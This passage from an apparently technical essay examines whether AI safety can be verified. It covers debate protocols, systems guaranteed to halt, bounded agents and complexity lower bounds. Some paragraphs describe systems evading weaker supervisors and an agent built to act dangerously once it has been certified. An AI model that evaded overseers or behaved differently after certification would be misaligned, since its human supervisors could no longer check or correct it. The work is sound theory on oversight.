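Debate can deal with much rarer violations. Alice writes down the random choices that lead the agent to take a forbidden action, and the judge replays that single run. This takes one statement, and a one-in-a-billion violation is as easy to check as a common one. Finding such a run may be very hard, and if Alice finds none, how much the judge learns depends on how likely her search was to find one if it existed.

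### Can restricting the agents make safety decidable?

Undecidability rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't stop us from understanding a particular one. For example, a computer that can run every program can also run one that prints 0 forever, which is predictable. Researchers have nevertheless used undecidability to argue that alignment is impossible to verify, or even that advanced AI must be unpredictable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably, but this doesn't follow from the theorems.

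*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building only systems guaranteed to halt. It assumes that a program can judge whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A standard neural network does a fixed amount of computation, so if its inputs are L bits long, we can in principle check its output for all 2ᴸ of them. It takes less computation to judge each output as it appears and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default.

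An agent that repeatedly calls a language model may run forever even if every call finishes. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend a step counter or some other mechanism that forces the whole agent into a final state. They acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned.

The limit on input length is essential. Pérez-Acle shows this with a program that takes a number n, runs a fixed program p for n steps, and outputs 1 if p has halted and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but it outputs 0 on every input exactly when p runs forever. So even among programs that always halt, no program can decide which ones always output 0. Guaranteed halting removes the unlimited search over running times, but the question still contains a "for all" over inputs.

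Franco and Gershenson model an agent that asks a computing device to run programs and adds the results to its context. They make safety decidable by keeping only the last L entries of the context, limiting each entry to numbers no larger than B, and giving every tool a time limit. They also assume that a program can recognise dangerous requests. The agent then has at most (B+3)ᴸ possible contexts, so it must eventually stop or repeat one. Removing any one of the three limits makes safety undecidable again.

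Even with all three limits, a verifier that can only observe the agent's responses to chosen contexts needs at least (B+1)ᴸ + L − 1 observations. For 60 entries of one bit each, that is more than a billion billion. Reading the agent's code doesn't help in the worst case. Franco and Gershenson prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the agent and its tools run in polynomial time and a program can recognise dangerous requests using polynomial memory.

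A polynomial-time judge can settle safety questions in PSPACE with the help of two debaters, because PSPACE is exactly the class covered by Irving and colleagues' theorem. Safety has been described as intractable, and the honest debater may still need exponential time.

Pérez-Acle proves a similar lower bound for a checker working alone. Given any checker, we can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own first T steps and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker can be right about this program only by taking roughly T steps, which leaves the program no time to act. The halving game needs only about log₂ T rounds, but this doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the debaters still have to determine what happens over all T steps. Melo and colleagues suggest a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps. The game would then need only about 80 rounds, but nobody could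 run the program for that long, so the debaters would have to understand it well enough to describe its later states.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answers Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem implies that no program can decide, for every safety requirement, whether that requirement holds on all possible finite hardware configurations. This is correct, but Melo and colleagues need to check only one system with a fixed input length, which Gumbau Mezquita agrees is decidable. Asking about all finite configurations makes the question Π1 because there are infinitely many of them.

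The objection is stronger for a system that rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for some ways of modifying programs, no algorithm can always tell whether the next modification will leave a program's safety status unchanged. A developer who has checked one version therefore can't assume that the next will be safe. If every version stays within the same limits on memory and input length, the developer can in principle check each one before running it.

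Gumbau Mezquita also argues that debate can't escape these limits, because a system can always evade a weaker supervisor, and a supervisor strong enough to prevent this can't itself be verified. The proof that weaker supervisors fail assumes that the supervisor chooses which inputs to inspect before seeing the system, so the system's behaviour can be changed on some other input. In a debate, Bob studies the system first and can point the judge to the altered input, so the proof doesn't apply. Bob still has to find that input, and if there are infinitely many inputs to search, his failure to find an altered one doesn't show that the system is safe.

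The impossibility results also apply to methods that certify only some agents. Franco and Gershenson prove that any method that never certifies an unsafe agent also misses a safe one. They build an agent that keeps checking whether the method has certified it and makes a dangerous request if it has. Certifying this agent would make it unsafe, so such a method never certifies it, and the agent stays safe forever. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers, each 64 to 409 characters long. Every program was less than 1,000 characters longer than the certifier it was built for.

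A developer can accept such omissions if the method approves every agent the developer needs. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that must always reach a decision can meet its obligations exactly when some decidable set contains every program it must admit and no forbidden one. The Linux kernel uses this approach for small extension programs, admitting only those that its verifier can prove safe. Such a gatekeeper may reject many safe programs. In Pérez-Acle's tests on small finite machines, a rule that admitted only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere in their description accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.
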